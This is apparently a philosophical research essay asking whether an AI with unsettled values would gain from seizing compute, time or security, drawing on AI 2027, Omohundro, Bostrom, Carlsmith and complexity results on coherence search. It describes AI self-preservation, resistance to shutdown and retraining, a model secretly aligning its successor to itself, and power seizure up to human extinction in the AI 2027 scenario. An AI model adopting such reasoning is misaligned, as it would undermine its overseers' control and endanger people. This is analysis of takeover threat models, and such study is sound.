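# Whether working out one's values is limited by compute, time or security

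## The argument from unsettled values to power

Researchers in AI safety have argued since at least 2008 that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The argument usually assumes that the system knows what it wants. But a system could also have many inclinations, some of them in conflict, and no settled view about which ones it would stand by, as people often do. This condition is *goal uncertainty*, and *value clarification* is the process by which an agent reduces it, whether by discovery, calculation or choice. An agent with goal uncertainty might want power to help it find out what it values. How good a reason this is depends on what limits value clarification. Seized resources could help if the agent lacks computation, time or protection from interference, but might do nothing if it lacks a new idea, experience or other people's criticism.

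The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes such an agent. By late 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human, at sixty times human speed. Agent-4 is working on its own successor, Agent-5, and secretly wants it to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. To build such a successor, Agent-4 has to know what serving it would involve, and it doesn't. It has many conflicting heuristics and cannot tell which of its preferences are real goals, which are only strategies, and which are urges it would disown. So it postpones most of the question and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering power and resources and removing threats. In the ending where nobody stops this, a further successor kills nearly all humans in 2030.

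According to a footnote to the passage in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 expects that a powerful, loyal successor will leave it better placed to achieve its own complex goals. The footnote adds in brackets that Agent-4 still has "lots of philosophy" and soul-searching to do about those goals. The motive is to be better placed to achieve the goals, and the soul-searching is an aside. The footnote therefore supports the claim that Agent-4 seizes power while its values are unsettled, which is weaker than the claim that it seizes power in order to settle them. Elsewhere in the passage, Agent-4 daydreams about how much it could learn with the whole world's industrial and scientific resources, but there *AI 2027* is describing a drive to learn and grow that Agent-4 already has.

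The passage states a possibility unusually clearly, but it is a scenario, not an observation. *AI 2027* calls its account of Agent-4's psychology "best-guess speculation" and says that it includes concrete details because the form required them. A companion document, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), lists six families of goals that such a system might end up with, ranging from the developers' written specification to reward itself, and describes the team as extremely uncertain among them.

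### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea behind the story is older. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example, in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to acquire them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

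Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its standard name and form. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include preserving itself, keeping its final goals intact, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Extra computers would let an agent run faster or longer, and extra matter would let it build backups and defences. Bostrom adds that an agent with no easy way of acquiring resources, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not benefit from trying to acquire them, and that an agent has no general reason to want knowledge that is useless for its goals.

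Omohundro and Bostrom mostly have in mind an agent with definite goals, but Omohundro includes a drive for the agent to "clarify what its goals actually are". Designers may bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm. The system can foresee that later versions of itself will modify themselves, and if those modifications are to serve its present goals, it should first make those goals explicit. For example, a robot that likes both chess and checkers has to work out how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what their values are, and that they want their beliefs about their values to stay open to self-discovery.

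### The argument in five premises

Putting goal uncertainty together with instrumental convergence gives an argument that runs as follows.

1. The agent's values are unsettled.
2. It wants them settled before it does anything it cannot take back.
3. Settling them goes better with more compute, more time and more security.
4. Seizure, which means taking resources or control without the permission of those who hold them, would supply these beyond what the agent is already free to use.
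5. The gain outweighs the risk of trying.

If all five hold, the agent has a reason to seize power whatever its values turn out to be. The argument would then apply to a great many possible agents, including ones whose eventual values are harmless.

The subject here is premise 3, that resources help an agent settle its values. The next two premises depend on it. If extra compute doesn't help an agent clarify its values, then how much compute a seizure would provide doesn't matter to this argument, and there is no gain to weigh against the risk.

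Decision theory gives good reason to want to settle one's values before acting (premise 2). Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of a piece of information, which is the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it ultimately cares about A or about B, and it has one irreversible act to devote to either. Acting now gives it a 50% chance of choosing the right one, and finding out first makes the right choice certain, so finding out is worth half of what is at stake. In the idealized model, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero when the answer would not change any decision.

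However, premise 2 can also count against the conclusion, because seizing power is often irreversible. An agent that thought it might turn out to value human lives, or its own honesty, would have to include the seizure among the acts to put off. In *AI 2027*, the machines scan their victims' brains for possible study or revival, but this gives little protection if they later come to value the lives they took. Agent-4 avoids the problem only because *AI 2027* stipulates that its drives include almost no concern for human preferences.

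Even the ruthless Agent-5 delays seizing power because of the risk. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but the humans might still manage to shut it down. The scenario notes that starting to colonize space a few years late would lose Agent-5 only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach. Acting through a successor adds another risk. *AI-2027 Response*, a reader's reply to the scenario, discusses Agent-4's "trust issues" with Agent-5 and describes the plan as an all-in bet on corrigibility, meaning Agent-5's continued willingness to defer to Agent-4. An agent that cannot yet state its own goals would have trouble checking whether its successor was still serving them. Estimating how strong the motive remains after all these deductions requires the answer to premise 3.

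### What counts as a bottleneck

Of the six inputs to value clarification, the *bottleneck* is the one whose increase, with the other five held fixed, would most help the agent clarify its values. For a fair comparison, the increases have to be of similar size, such as a doubling of each input. Nobody has a unit for insight, so any ranking will be rough.

An agent needs compute to work out its values, because all thinking takes calculation, but an agent with a datacenter does not necessarily need more. The argument should start from the agent's *permitted resources*, meaning the compute, time and protection it has without seizing anything. Which resource is the bottleneck can also change over time. An agent that gets only ten minutes to think is short of time, whatever else it lacks, but after ten years it may be short of something else.

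Much then depends on whether the inputs can substitute for one another. A baker who runs out of fresh yeast can use dried yeast, but more flour won't help a baker who has no yeast at all. If compute can replace insight as dried yeast replaces fresh, an agent could make up for a shortage of ideas by doing much more thinking, and premise 3 would hold very widely. If compute and insight are instead like flour and yeast, extra compute won't help an agent that lacks insight.

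*AI 2027* describes two cases in ordinary research where thinking labour is abundant but something it must be combined with is scarce. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at first think at about fifty times human speed, but they speed up progress on algorithms by only about fifty times because the company lacks computers on which to run the experiments. The human safety team can write code for experiments rapidly, but it has to wait for human judgment because it cannot trust its AI assistants to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good.

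By the time Agent-4 confronts the question of its real goals in AI 2027, it has 300,000 researchers working at sixty times human speed, or 18 million researcher-years per calendar year. Soon afterwards it understands its own cognition well enough to rewrite it as readable code. It does this on OpenBrain's machines, before anyone has seized anything. AI 2027 evidently does not assume that this much labour would settle the question automatically, since Agent-4 puts it off. A story is weak evidence, and fear of discovery would explain the delay as well as a lack of insight would, but the story fairly illustrates how an agent could have abundant compute and still have unsettled values.

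Six inputs are candidates for the bottleneck:

- *Compute* is the amount of calculation available to the agent, including the number of copies of itself it can run.
- *Time* is how long the agent has before it must act or loses the chance to.
- *Security* is protection of the agent and its reasoning from shutdown, retraining and manipulation.
- *Conceptual insight* is a new concept, distinction or argument that changes which answers are available, as opposed to more work within existing concepts.
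- *Experience* is contact with situations and outcomes that the agent could not fully reconstruct by reasoning about them.
- *Exchange with others* is argument, criticism and testimony from minds that do not share the agent's starting points.

Successfully seizing power could plausibly bring an agent compute, time and security. It is much less clear that it would bring insight, and an agent that has subdued everyone who might disagree with it may find it harder to get honest criticism.

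### Other reasons to want resources

An agent with unsettled values may want resources to work out what it values. It may also want to have resources left to act on its values once it knows them, and to keep anyone from changing it in the meantime. An agent could have one of these motives without the others, but people who discuss passages like the one about Agent-4 tend to treat them as the same.

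An agent would have a reason to keep its resources even if nothing limited its ability to work out its values. If it were certain to learn them tomorrow with no effort, it would still want the means to act on them. This is ordinary instrumental convergence applied to a goal the agent has yet to identify. How strong this reason is depends on what sort of goal the agent expects to find. If it expects a *satiable goal*, one that a modest amount of resources can fully satisfy, hoarding gains it little. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might still acquire resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32. But he assumes that acquiring them has no relevant downside for the agent, and seizing power from people who would resist has serious downsides.

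The wish to avoid being changed corresponds to what Bostrom calls *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reason can also apply to an agent without settled goals, because Bostrom distinguishes changing one's goals from changing one's beliefs about them. Such an agent could welcome an argument that revised its view of what it values and still object to retraining that replaced the dispositions it was trying to understand.

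Security is the hardest of the six inputs to classify because it serves both this motive and the wish to find out. Protection from manipulation may help an agent reason its way to a better answer. It may also just preserve the answer the agent would have reached anyway. Only the first effect concerns bottlenecks. Of the three motives, only the wish to find out depends wholly on what limits value clarification. Showing that compute, time and security don't limit it would remove that motive but leave the other two.

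### Why language models make this a live question

For most of the time since 2008, an AI system that reasoned about its own goals was a thought experiment. The systems now in use are language models, neural networks trained first on huge quantities of text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes a final goal into them. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, argues that agents built this way will reason about their own goals because they are good at their tasks.

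His example is an imagined near-future agent called SuperClaude, which is assembling product reviews for a user. It breaks long tasks into subgoals. Each time it finishes one, it asks why it was doing that and moves up to the larger goal the step was for, until it reaches the user's request. Usually it will then hand over the results and stop, but the same habit could lead it to ask why it follows the user's requests at all. The request differs from the subgoals beneath it only by some sort of tag that marks it as the top goal, and on inspection it plainly isn't. What lies above it is unclear, because SuperClaude's training has pushed it to be helpful, harmless and honest, to pursue whatever goal appears in its instructions, and to solve problems by reasoning, and the priorities among these exist only implicitly in its weights and habits. The same training has also taught it to resolve uncertainties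 in its goals when it meets them, so it could try to resolve this large one too.

Herd adds a reason why the agent might want to settle its values soon. Once an agent with several open-ended goals notices that they compete for effort, it can see that its future self might neglect or overwrite the most important ones. It therefore has a reason to fix an order of priority and enforce it, but it should first be sure the order is right. This is close to premise 2, but it follows from the agent's practical need to manage competing goals.

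Herd acknowledges that no one can predict where the reasoning would end up. SuperClaude might conclude that its goal, so far as it has one, is to follow instructions. It might decide that harmlessness outranks everything and requires forcing people to be safe. Or it might try to merge its various habits into a new goal that nobody intended. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that an AI reflecting carefully would repair its flawed goals and converge on human ones. It argues that an AI would use its current preferences to guide the revision, so preferences that started out alien would very likely stay alien.

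As of September 2025, Herd had found no empirical study of what happens when language models reason at length about their own top-level goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether GPT-4-era models would move sensibly from a subgoal to its parent goal, but did not extend to top-level goals. The other evidence was anecdotal, such as long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, and a session of Herd's own in which Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, unprompted, preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Because a conversation can easily lead a model into such talk, these cases show that models can produce this reasoning, but not how often it would arise or last in ordinary work.

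Herd's argument supports the premises that the agent's values are unsettled and that it wants them settled, but it supports the premise about resources much less. SuperClaude starts questioning its goals at the end of a job on product reviews, when the results are ready to hand over, and nothing in the example shows that more compute or time would help it reach a better answer.

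## What there is to work out: a fact, a calculation or a choice

How much compute helps with a question depends on the kind of question. You learn what is in a locked box by opening it, and you learn the product of two long numbers by multiplying them. Parents naming a child can research names for years, but they still have to choose one. An agent asking what it ultimately values could be in any of these positions or, if there are moral truths, in the position of a scientist with an open problem.

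Suppose an AI research assistant was rewarded in training for making discoveries and for pleasing the people who rated its work. It now has a year of computing time, which it could spend on a branch of mathematics that would teach it a great deal but that nobody would thank it for, or on something people would love but that would teach it nothing. It is drawn to both and hasn't settled which matters more. Four accounts of what values are differ on what it would need to settle this.

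### Values as facts about the agent's make-up

On the simplest account, an agent's values are facts about its present make-up. It values discovery if it now contains something that plays the right role, such as a stored goal that steers its choices towards discovery. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the pure example of Clippy, an imaginary robot with a slot in its architecture where the programmers have written an instruction to maximize paperclips. Anyone can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot.

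A language model has no such slot, so the assistant would have to inspect its own network or experiment on itself. Suppose it suspects that it seeks approval only because, during training, people who approved of its work gave it more interesting problems. It can put copies of itself in situations where approval doesn't lead to more research and see whether they still seek approval. If they stop, approval was only a means to research and the conflict disappears; otherwise, the assistant values both approval and research.

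Compute helps with this, but the mechanism is finite, so a limited number of tests should reveal most of what matters. The assistant is more likely to lack access to its own weights, which its developers may not allow, and a way to tell a value from a habit. Suppose that in tests it favours approval in 60% of close decisions and discovery in 40%. It may value approval more, or it may just give in to approval more often, and further tests would only make the percentages more exact. To tell which, it needs conceptual insight into what valuing is. Its make-up may also contain no rate of exchange between the two values, in which case, on this account, there is nothing further to find.

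### Values as the output of a procedure

People can be wrong about what they want, so many philosophers who base value on an agent's attitudes correct those attitudes first. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. An *idealization procedure* extends this correction to harder questions by improving an agent's information or reasoning in a specified way. The result is supposed to show what the agent values.

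The view that values are the output of such a procedure is called *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable, relative to an agent, if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after idealization. The word "because" means that these attitudes make the thing valuable, so the idealized agent is not merely detecting a value that was already there.

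Philosophers have proposed several versions. In 1952, Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, and has no personal stake. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. David Lewis held in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when imagining it as fully as possible.

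Yudkowsky turned the idea into a proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes converge. He names three ways an extrapolation can go badly: *spread*, when its result is unpredictable; *muddle*, when the extrapolated wishes contradict one another; and *distance*, when the result would be hard to explain to the person it started from.

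The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but its list of improvements can also be applied to a single agent. Compute supplies only some of them. Yudkowsky uses "thinking faster" to include thinking with more computing power, so compute contributes to that directly. Knowing more takes information, and calculation can provide only part of it. Growing up together takes other people, and Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell.

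Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a procedure precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to identify the right goal instead of giving it the goal itself. Roughly, Christiano's definition places a mathematical model of a human brain in a hypothetical environment with practically unlimited computing power. Whatever the simulated person eventually decides determines the AI's goal. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

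Once the procedure is fixed, value clarification becomes a calculation. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes asking what is right as asking for the output of the logical function that extrapolates our current way of making decisions. The assistant would then be uncertain about its values in the way that someone is uncertain about the billionth digit of pi. The definition already determines the answer, but the assistant hasn't calculated it.

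The argument for seizing resources is strongest on this account. Suppose the assistant's procedure is to let 1,000 copies of itself debate for a century, and its permitted resources cover ten copies for a week. The procedure needs about 520,000 times the resources the assistant is permitted to use.

The agent may still not need to run the whole procedure. A chess player can see that a position is lost without playing it out, and Christiano's proposal relies on the same kind of prediction. No real computer could run his hypothetical environment, so the AI is supposed to reason about what the simulated person would probably decide. If such reasoning works well, the agent may be able to make a good estimate with the resources it is permitted to use. But if it can't predict the result without running most of the process, it could want an enormous amount of hardware.

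### Carlsmith's argument against a privileged procedure

All of this assumes that the agent has a procedure. Carlsmith, though inclined towards idealizing subjectivism, argued in 2021 that this assumption is a problem for the view.

His argument starts from the fact that most agents are unlike Clippy. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the contents of the slot had not changed. We can't do this for an agent with many conflicting attitudes, because idealizing subjectivism defines its values as whatever the procedure produces. We also can't check the output against an independent truth about value, since the view denies that there is one.

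An agent could work out its values in many ways. It could gather all the relevant information, imagine the outcomes more vividly, or let copies of itself argue and vote. It could also adjust its judgments and principles until they fit together, a state called *reflective equilibrium*, which can itself be reached in many ways. Brainwashing is also a procedure that starts with an agent and ends with a set of values, so some criterion has to distinguish the procedures that improve values from those that damage them.

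Different procedures may also give different results. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will see it as brainwashing, but after reading it will see it as an insight. These views can't both guide the choice of whether a procedure should include the novel. Even if every procedure eventually includes every book, the order may matter. One copy of the assistant might start with the lives of solitary mathematicians and another with a year of helping grateful patients, and each might interpret everything afterwards based on how it began.

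There is a little anecdotal evidence from people that order matters. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were about five to seven years old. They doubt that the thought would have had the same effect on another day. None of them can rerun their childhood to check, so their reports make this dependence on order plausible but don't show how common it is.

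Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for something outside the agent that could select the right procedure, because an agent that has it has learned everything there is to learn about the world. But he accepts a view associated with David Hume, that you can learn from facts about the world how to reach your ends, but not which ends to have. Even if the assistant knew every consequence of both projects, it would still have to weigh discovery against approval. Full information would also require a very strange mind. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which urges him to create something he can't understand. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong. Other supposed improvements, such as empathy, calm or freedom from bias, already involve judgments about what a good reasoner is like.

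The agent's own attitudes may not select a procedure either. It may be as conflicted about procedures as it is about everything else, like a group that can't agree on a voting method and tries to settle it by a vote. Letting its present attitudes decide also puts those attitudes beyond criticism. Someone who learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up something they cherish can reasonably conclude that the method is at fault. Appealing instead to the attitudes the agent would have after idealization is circular. Almost any procedure, including thorough enough brainwashing, can produce an agent that approves of it.

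Carlsmith concludes that, unless certain strong empirical assumptions hold, no idealized self has automatic authority over the actual one. An agent can treat its possible idealized selves as advisers, but it has to decide how far to trust each.

More compute lets the assistant run each procedure for longer, but it doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. Suppose the assistant runs ten procedures, and seven favour discovery while three favour approval. With ten times the compute, it could run each one ten times as long. If the split remained, the assistant would only be more certain of the split. It could go with the majority, but majority voting is also a procedure, and the assistant would need a reason to adopt it.

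The extra runs are still useful, because someone choosing between advisers would like to know what each would recommend, and compute can supply that. It could also show which step makes the procedures diverge. But once the agent understands the main disagreements, further runs will help less and less.

Carlsmith also raises the problem of where to stop. Suppose we define your values as what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The problem affects how we define the ideal, but an agent making a practical decision only needs a process it trusts more than its present judgment. An agent that insisted on the full ideal could always use more compute, so it might well want to seize a datacenter, even though the extra compute would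 not settle the question.

### Two replies

One reply is that the procedures may agree on most questions. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's proposal also uses partial agreement, by giving more weight to warnings from distant extrapolated selves than to their positive instructions.

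Every procedure the assistant takes seriously would probably rule out faking discoveries to win approval. That is useful guidance, but a few short and varied runs should be enough to reveal it. The procedures could be expected to give different answers about how to weigh real discovery against honest approval. The reply supports seizing resources only if procedures that give different answers in short runs would give the same answer in very long ones. They might, but nobody has run even one of these procedures to the end, so the agent would be taking a large risk for an agreement it has no particular reason to expect.

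Betting on eventual agreement seems to work only for an agent that has no moral convictions yet. The argument for the bet is that if the procedures never agree, no answer was better than another, so the agent has lost nothing. But an agent that already cares a great deal about something could lose it to a procedure whose result was partly arbitrary. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, argues that a related bet, on there being a moral truth, has the same limit.

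The other reply is that an agent may already have settled views about procedures. If everything in the assistant's make-up supports letting a panel of copies hear both sides and vote, it already has a procedure and only has to do the calculation. Carlsmith would answer that the assistant could be mistaken in relying on the panel. But if nothing in its make-up counts against the panel, it's hard to see what the mistake would be, at least for a subjectivist.

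I think this reply succeeds for the agents it describes, because an agent with a fixed procedure and an unfinished calculation has a reason to want more compute. I am less sure how many such agents there will be. Training that leaves an agent muddled about discovery and approval probably hasn't given it clear views that all agree on how to resolve the muddle. Herd's imagined SuperClaude, for example, has a habit of resolving uncertainties in its goals, but Herd's description doesn't give it a single method for doing so.

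### Under-defined values and commitment

Gloor calls an agent's values *under-defined* if there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even given everything there is to know about the agent. Values can be more or less under-defined. For instance, an agent might definitely care about other people, but there might be no fact about how it weighs the interests of people who don't exist yet.

Gloor tests whether unlimited resources would remove the problem by imagining a very good place to think, with a superintelligent adviser, simulated conversations with anyone you like, and virtual experiments on copies of yourself. You could find out what you would have valued if you had met the same ideas in a different order. But you would still have to decide whom to talk to, whether to trust a copy after enhancing its mind, and when to stop. You would also be away from the competition and urgent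 problems that ordinarily shape people's values, and would have to judge whether their absence made your thinking purer or just stranger.

These are judgment calls, and Gloor asks why someone qualified to make them before reflecting shouldn't also be qualified to form other convictions that early. He thinks the truth about whether idealized values are discovered or created lies somewhere in between. If runs of the assistant that differed only in the order in which they read the material ended with different values, the compute would have shown that the assistant's values were under-defined but would not have made them more definite.

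This leaves room for an account, developed by the philosopher Ruth Chang in her work on hard choices, on which agents partly make their values by committing to them. In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equal either. If the assistant's two projects were equal in value, a slight improvement to the mathematics, such as one extra theorem, would make it the better option. But the assistant may well find that it is as torn as before. Chang calls such options *on a par*. When the reasons an agent is given leave the options on a par, it can commit to one and so create a reason that it didn't have before. If the assistant commits itself to being a discoverer, that commitment counts in favour of discovery the next time the two projects conflict.

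Carlsmith comes close to this position, which he compares to existentialism. An agent that always tries to match what some better version of itself would choose can get stuck, because the better version has to choose too. Even Yudkowsky, whose proposal looks like pure calculation, thought it unlikely that there was one grand theory of morality to find. He expected people would have to find the answer "by making the decision".

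If what the assistant lacks is commitment, seizing resources would help it very little, because committing takes almost no compute and the assistant can do it today. It should understand the options first, which may take experience or advice, but after that there is nothing further to find out by waiting. More copies could even make matters worse, since thousands of them might commit to different things and then have to agree on which commitment bound them all. Once committed, the assistant would want to stop anyone from training the commitment away, but it would be trying to avoid being changed rather than to work out its values.

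One objection is that a commitment with no standard behind it is arbitrary, like tossing a coin. Carlsmith replies, in part, that people toss coins when they don't mind which option they get, whereas someone making this kind of choice does mind. He admits he has no worked-out account of what else distinguishes such a choice from a coin toss. An agent that found commitment arbitrary might keep looking for an answer, but the objection is no reason to think there is one.

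### A moral truth independent of the agent

*Moral realism* here means the view that some truths about what is right or valuable don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For example, it might be true that knowledge is worth having whatever anyone thinks of it, and that approval is worth having only when it is deserved. If moral realism is true, the assistant could be wrong even if all ten of its procedures agreed.

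Realism removes one of Carlsmith's difficulties, how to choose between procedures, because the best procedure is the one that most reliably finds the truth. Realists also have an answer, in principle, to the question of when to stop reflecting. As Gloor notes, they should form convictions when they see which answers are correct.

Whether the assistant would lack compute or something else depends on how anyone comes to know moral truths. If they follow from premises it already accepts, as theorems follow from axioms, more compute could help a great deal. If finding them requires a concept nobody has thought of, or some acquaintance with grief or friendship, more compute might not help at all. There is also no agreed way to check which methods find moral truths, whereas a weather forecaster can compare two methods against the next day's weather. If the assistant's method is unreliable, more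 compute could lead it further from the truth.

A moral truth would give the assistant a motive only if it cared about moral truth. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* contrasts mistaken predictions with goals that people would find weird. Almost any AI has a reason to correct its predictions, because accuracy helps with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no similar reason to correct that goal, because keeping it makes the cheesecakes more likely to be baked. An agent that did care about moral truth would have to accept that seizing power might be wrong.

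Gloor thinks moral realism is probably false, because ideas such as doing good impartially can be made precise in several equally defensible ways. Philosophers' long disagreement about such ideas fits that view, but it would also fit a moral truth that was very hard to find. The assistant doesn't have to settle this before it starts, because its conflict may contain several kinds of question. It can test whether it wants approval only as a means to more research, and work out whether it would still want its raters' approval after learning that they never read its work. Both take little compute or time. A seizure would have to be justified by how much it helped with whatever trade-off remained. More compute would help with that trade-off only if the assistant already had a procedure to run or could reach a moral truth by calculation.

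## More compute

Philosophers work mostly by thinking. If an agent can work out its values in the same way, more compute should help, because the agent could think more.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a strong case of this kind in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Philosophy is mostly *a priori*, meaning that people do it by reasoning, without new observations. Nobody needs a laboratory to think about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose between boxes when someone has already predicted your choice. Once AI labour is plentiful, philosophy could therefore go quickly, while a lot of other research will still have to wait for physical processes such as cell growth. Evolution also selected people for reproduction and gave them some philosophical ability by accident, so developers who aimed for that ability should be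 able to do better. Some of the new labour could go into designing better philosophical methods.

The post is about finding moral truths, but the argument carries over to an agent thinking about its own values. Bentham's Bulldog gives only about a 60% chance that it is possible, even in principle, to build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The a priori point is a reason to expect any progress to be fast, but Bentham's Bulldog grants that it doesn't show AI will be good at philosophy. Careful reasoning might only make an agent's beliefs more consistent, in which case an agent with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. If future systems were only like very sharp human philosophers, they would probably disagree about the hard questions, as human philosophers do.

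The a priori argument rules out physical experiments as a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that compute is the bottleneck instead. And if philosophy takes only thinking, an agent with a datacenter already has much of what it needs.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that someone's values would be easier to find if they were whatever that person would care about under certain conditions, because an AI could check what that was. This is right if something determines which conditions count, but Carlsmith argued that for most agents nothing does.

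### Looking for the most coherent set of judgments

To estimate how much compute would help, we need a definite task. One is the search in reflective equilibrium for the set of judgments and principles that fits together best.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) turns finding coherence into a mathematical problem. You start with a list of elements, which in ethics are principles and particular judgments. Some pairs support each other, and some conflict. Each of these relations is a constraint, weighted by its strength. You then accept or reject each element. You satisfy a supporting pair's constraint by accepting both elements or rejecting both, and a conflicting pair's constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent set of choices is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

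Take the research assistant that is torn between discovery and approval, and suppose it has two principles and two judgments about cases:

- Discovery: it should do whatever teaches it most.
- Approval: it should do whatever people would thank it for.
- Proof: it should finish a proof that nobody will read.
- Drop: it should drop a project that its raters dislike.

Discovery and Approval conflict, with a weight of 3. Proof supports Discovery and Drop supports Approval, each with a weight of 2. If the assistant accepts all four, it satisfies only the two supporting constraints and scores 4. If it accepts Discovery and Proof and rejects Approval and Drop, it satisfies all three constraints and scores 7.

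But accepting Approval and Drop and rejecting the others also scores 7. Under these rules, the score depends only on whether two elements are in the same pile, so swapping the accepted and rejected piles never changes it. The exact opposite of the most coherent set of values is therefore equally coherent.

Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this kind of problem in science by favouring the results of observation and experiment, though they don't guarantee that every such result is accepted. They concede that the problem is more serious in ethics, where it isn't obvious how coherence could justify a judgment such as "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people". It is also harder to say what an agent should favour when the elements are values. The assistant could favour the judgments it feels surest of, but training may have made it sure of the wrong ones. At best, then, the search finds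 the most coherent way to build on what the agent already trusts, which is not the same as finding its values.

### How far 1,000 times the compute goes

Each element can go in either pile, so every new element doubles the number of possible sortings. With 100 elements there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sortings, too many for any computer to check. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best sorting is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that always finds it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which computer scientists have found none. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of elements. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

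How much seizing compute would help depends on how quickly the compute needed for the search grows with the number of judgments. The table shows how many judgments an agent could reconcile with more compute if its permitted compute is enough for 60.

| How the cost grows | With 1,000 times the compute | With 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of judgments | 60,000 | 60,000,000 |
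| With the square of the number | about 1,900 | 60,000 |
| Doubling with each added judgment | 70 | 80 |

If each additional judgment doubles the compute needed, 1,000 times the compute lets the agent handle only about ten more judgments, because ten doublings multiply the compute needed by 1,024. If the compute needed grows with the square of the number of judgments, the agent can handle about 32 times as many, because 32 squared is 1,024. This would be roughly the case if, for example, the main work were comparing every judgment with every other.

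Seized compute matters most in a middle range, where the task is too big for the permitted compute but small enough for the seized compute. An agent with only 50 judgments to reconcile doesn't need to seize any. With 5,000, even 1,000 times the compute wouldn't let it finish, unless the compute needed grew more slowly than the square of the number of judgments. If each added judgment doubles the compute needed, the middle range is 61 to 70 judgments. If the compute needed grows with the square, the range is 61 to about 1,900. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Thagard and Verbeurgt don't discuss it.

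### What good approximations change

An agent doesn't always need the perfect answer, and getting close can take far less compute. One of the methods that Thagard and Verbeurgt describe starts with a random sorting, moves whichever element would raise the score most, and repeats this until no move helps. Another represents each element as a node in a small neural network and runs the network until it settles. Supporting nodes switch each other on, and conflicting nodes switch each other off. Their largest networks had more than 400 nodes and 10,000 links and settled in under 200 rounds. That takes a few million simple calculations, which a phone can do in about a second.

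Neither method is guaranteed to get close to the best possible score, but Thagard and Verbeurgt also adapted one that always reaches at least 87.8% of it. Its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the list. When they compared it with the neural networks on existing examples, the results were the same except for how the two methods broke ties.

This makes the case for seizing compute much weaker. If a good approximation is enough, the search is easy and the permitted compute is sufficient. That compute may even be enough to work out which judgments conflict. With 1,000 judgments, there are about 500,000 pairs to compare. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* at first think at about fifty times human speed. If the work divided neatly among them and each pair took a human researcher an hour, they would finish in about two minutes, or in about twelve days if each pair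 took a year.

Approximation can also help when an agent's conclusions depend on the order in which it met the arguments. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a method that takes the elements one at a time and never goes back, and they find that its answer depends heavily on which element comes first. The better methods consider all the elements together. An agent's conclusions may therefore depend on order partly because it never went back over the arguments, and a modest amount of compute could fix that part of the problem.

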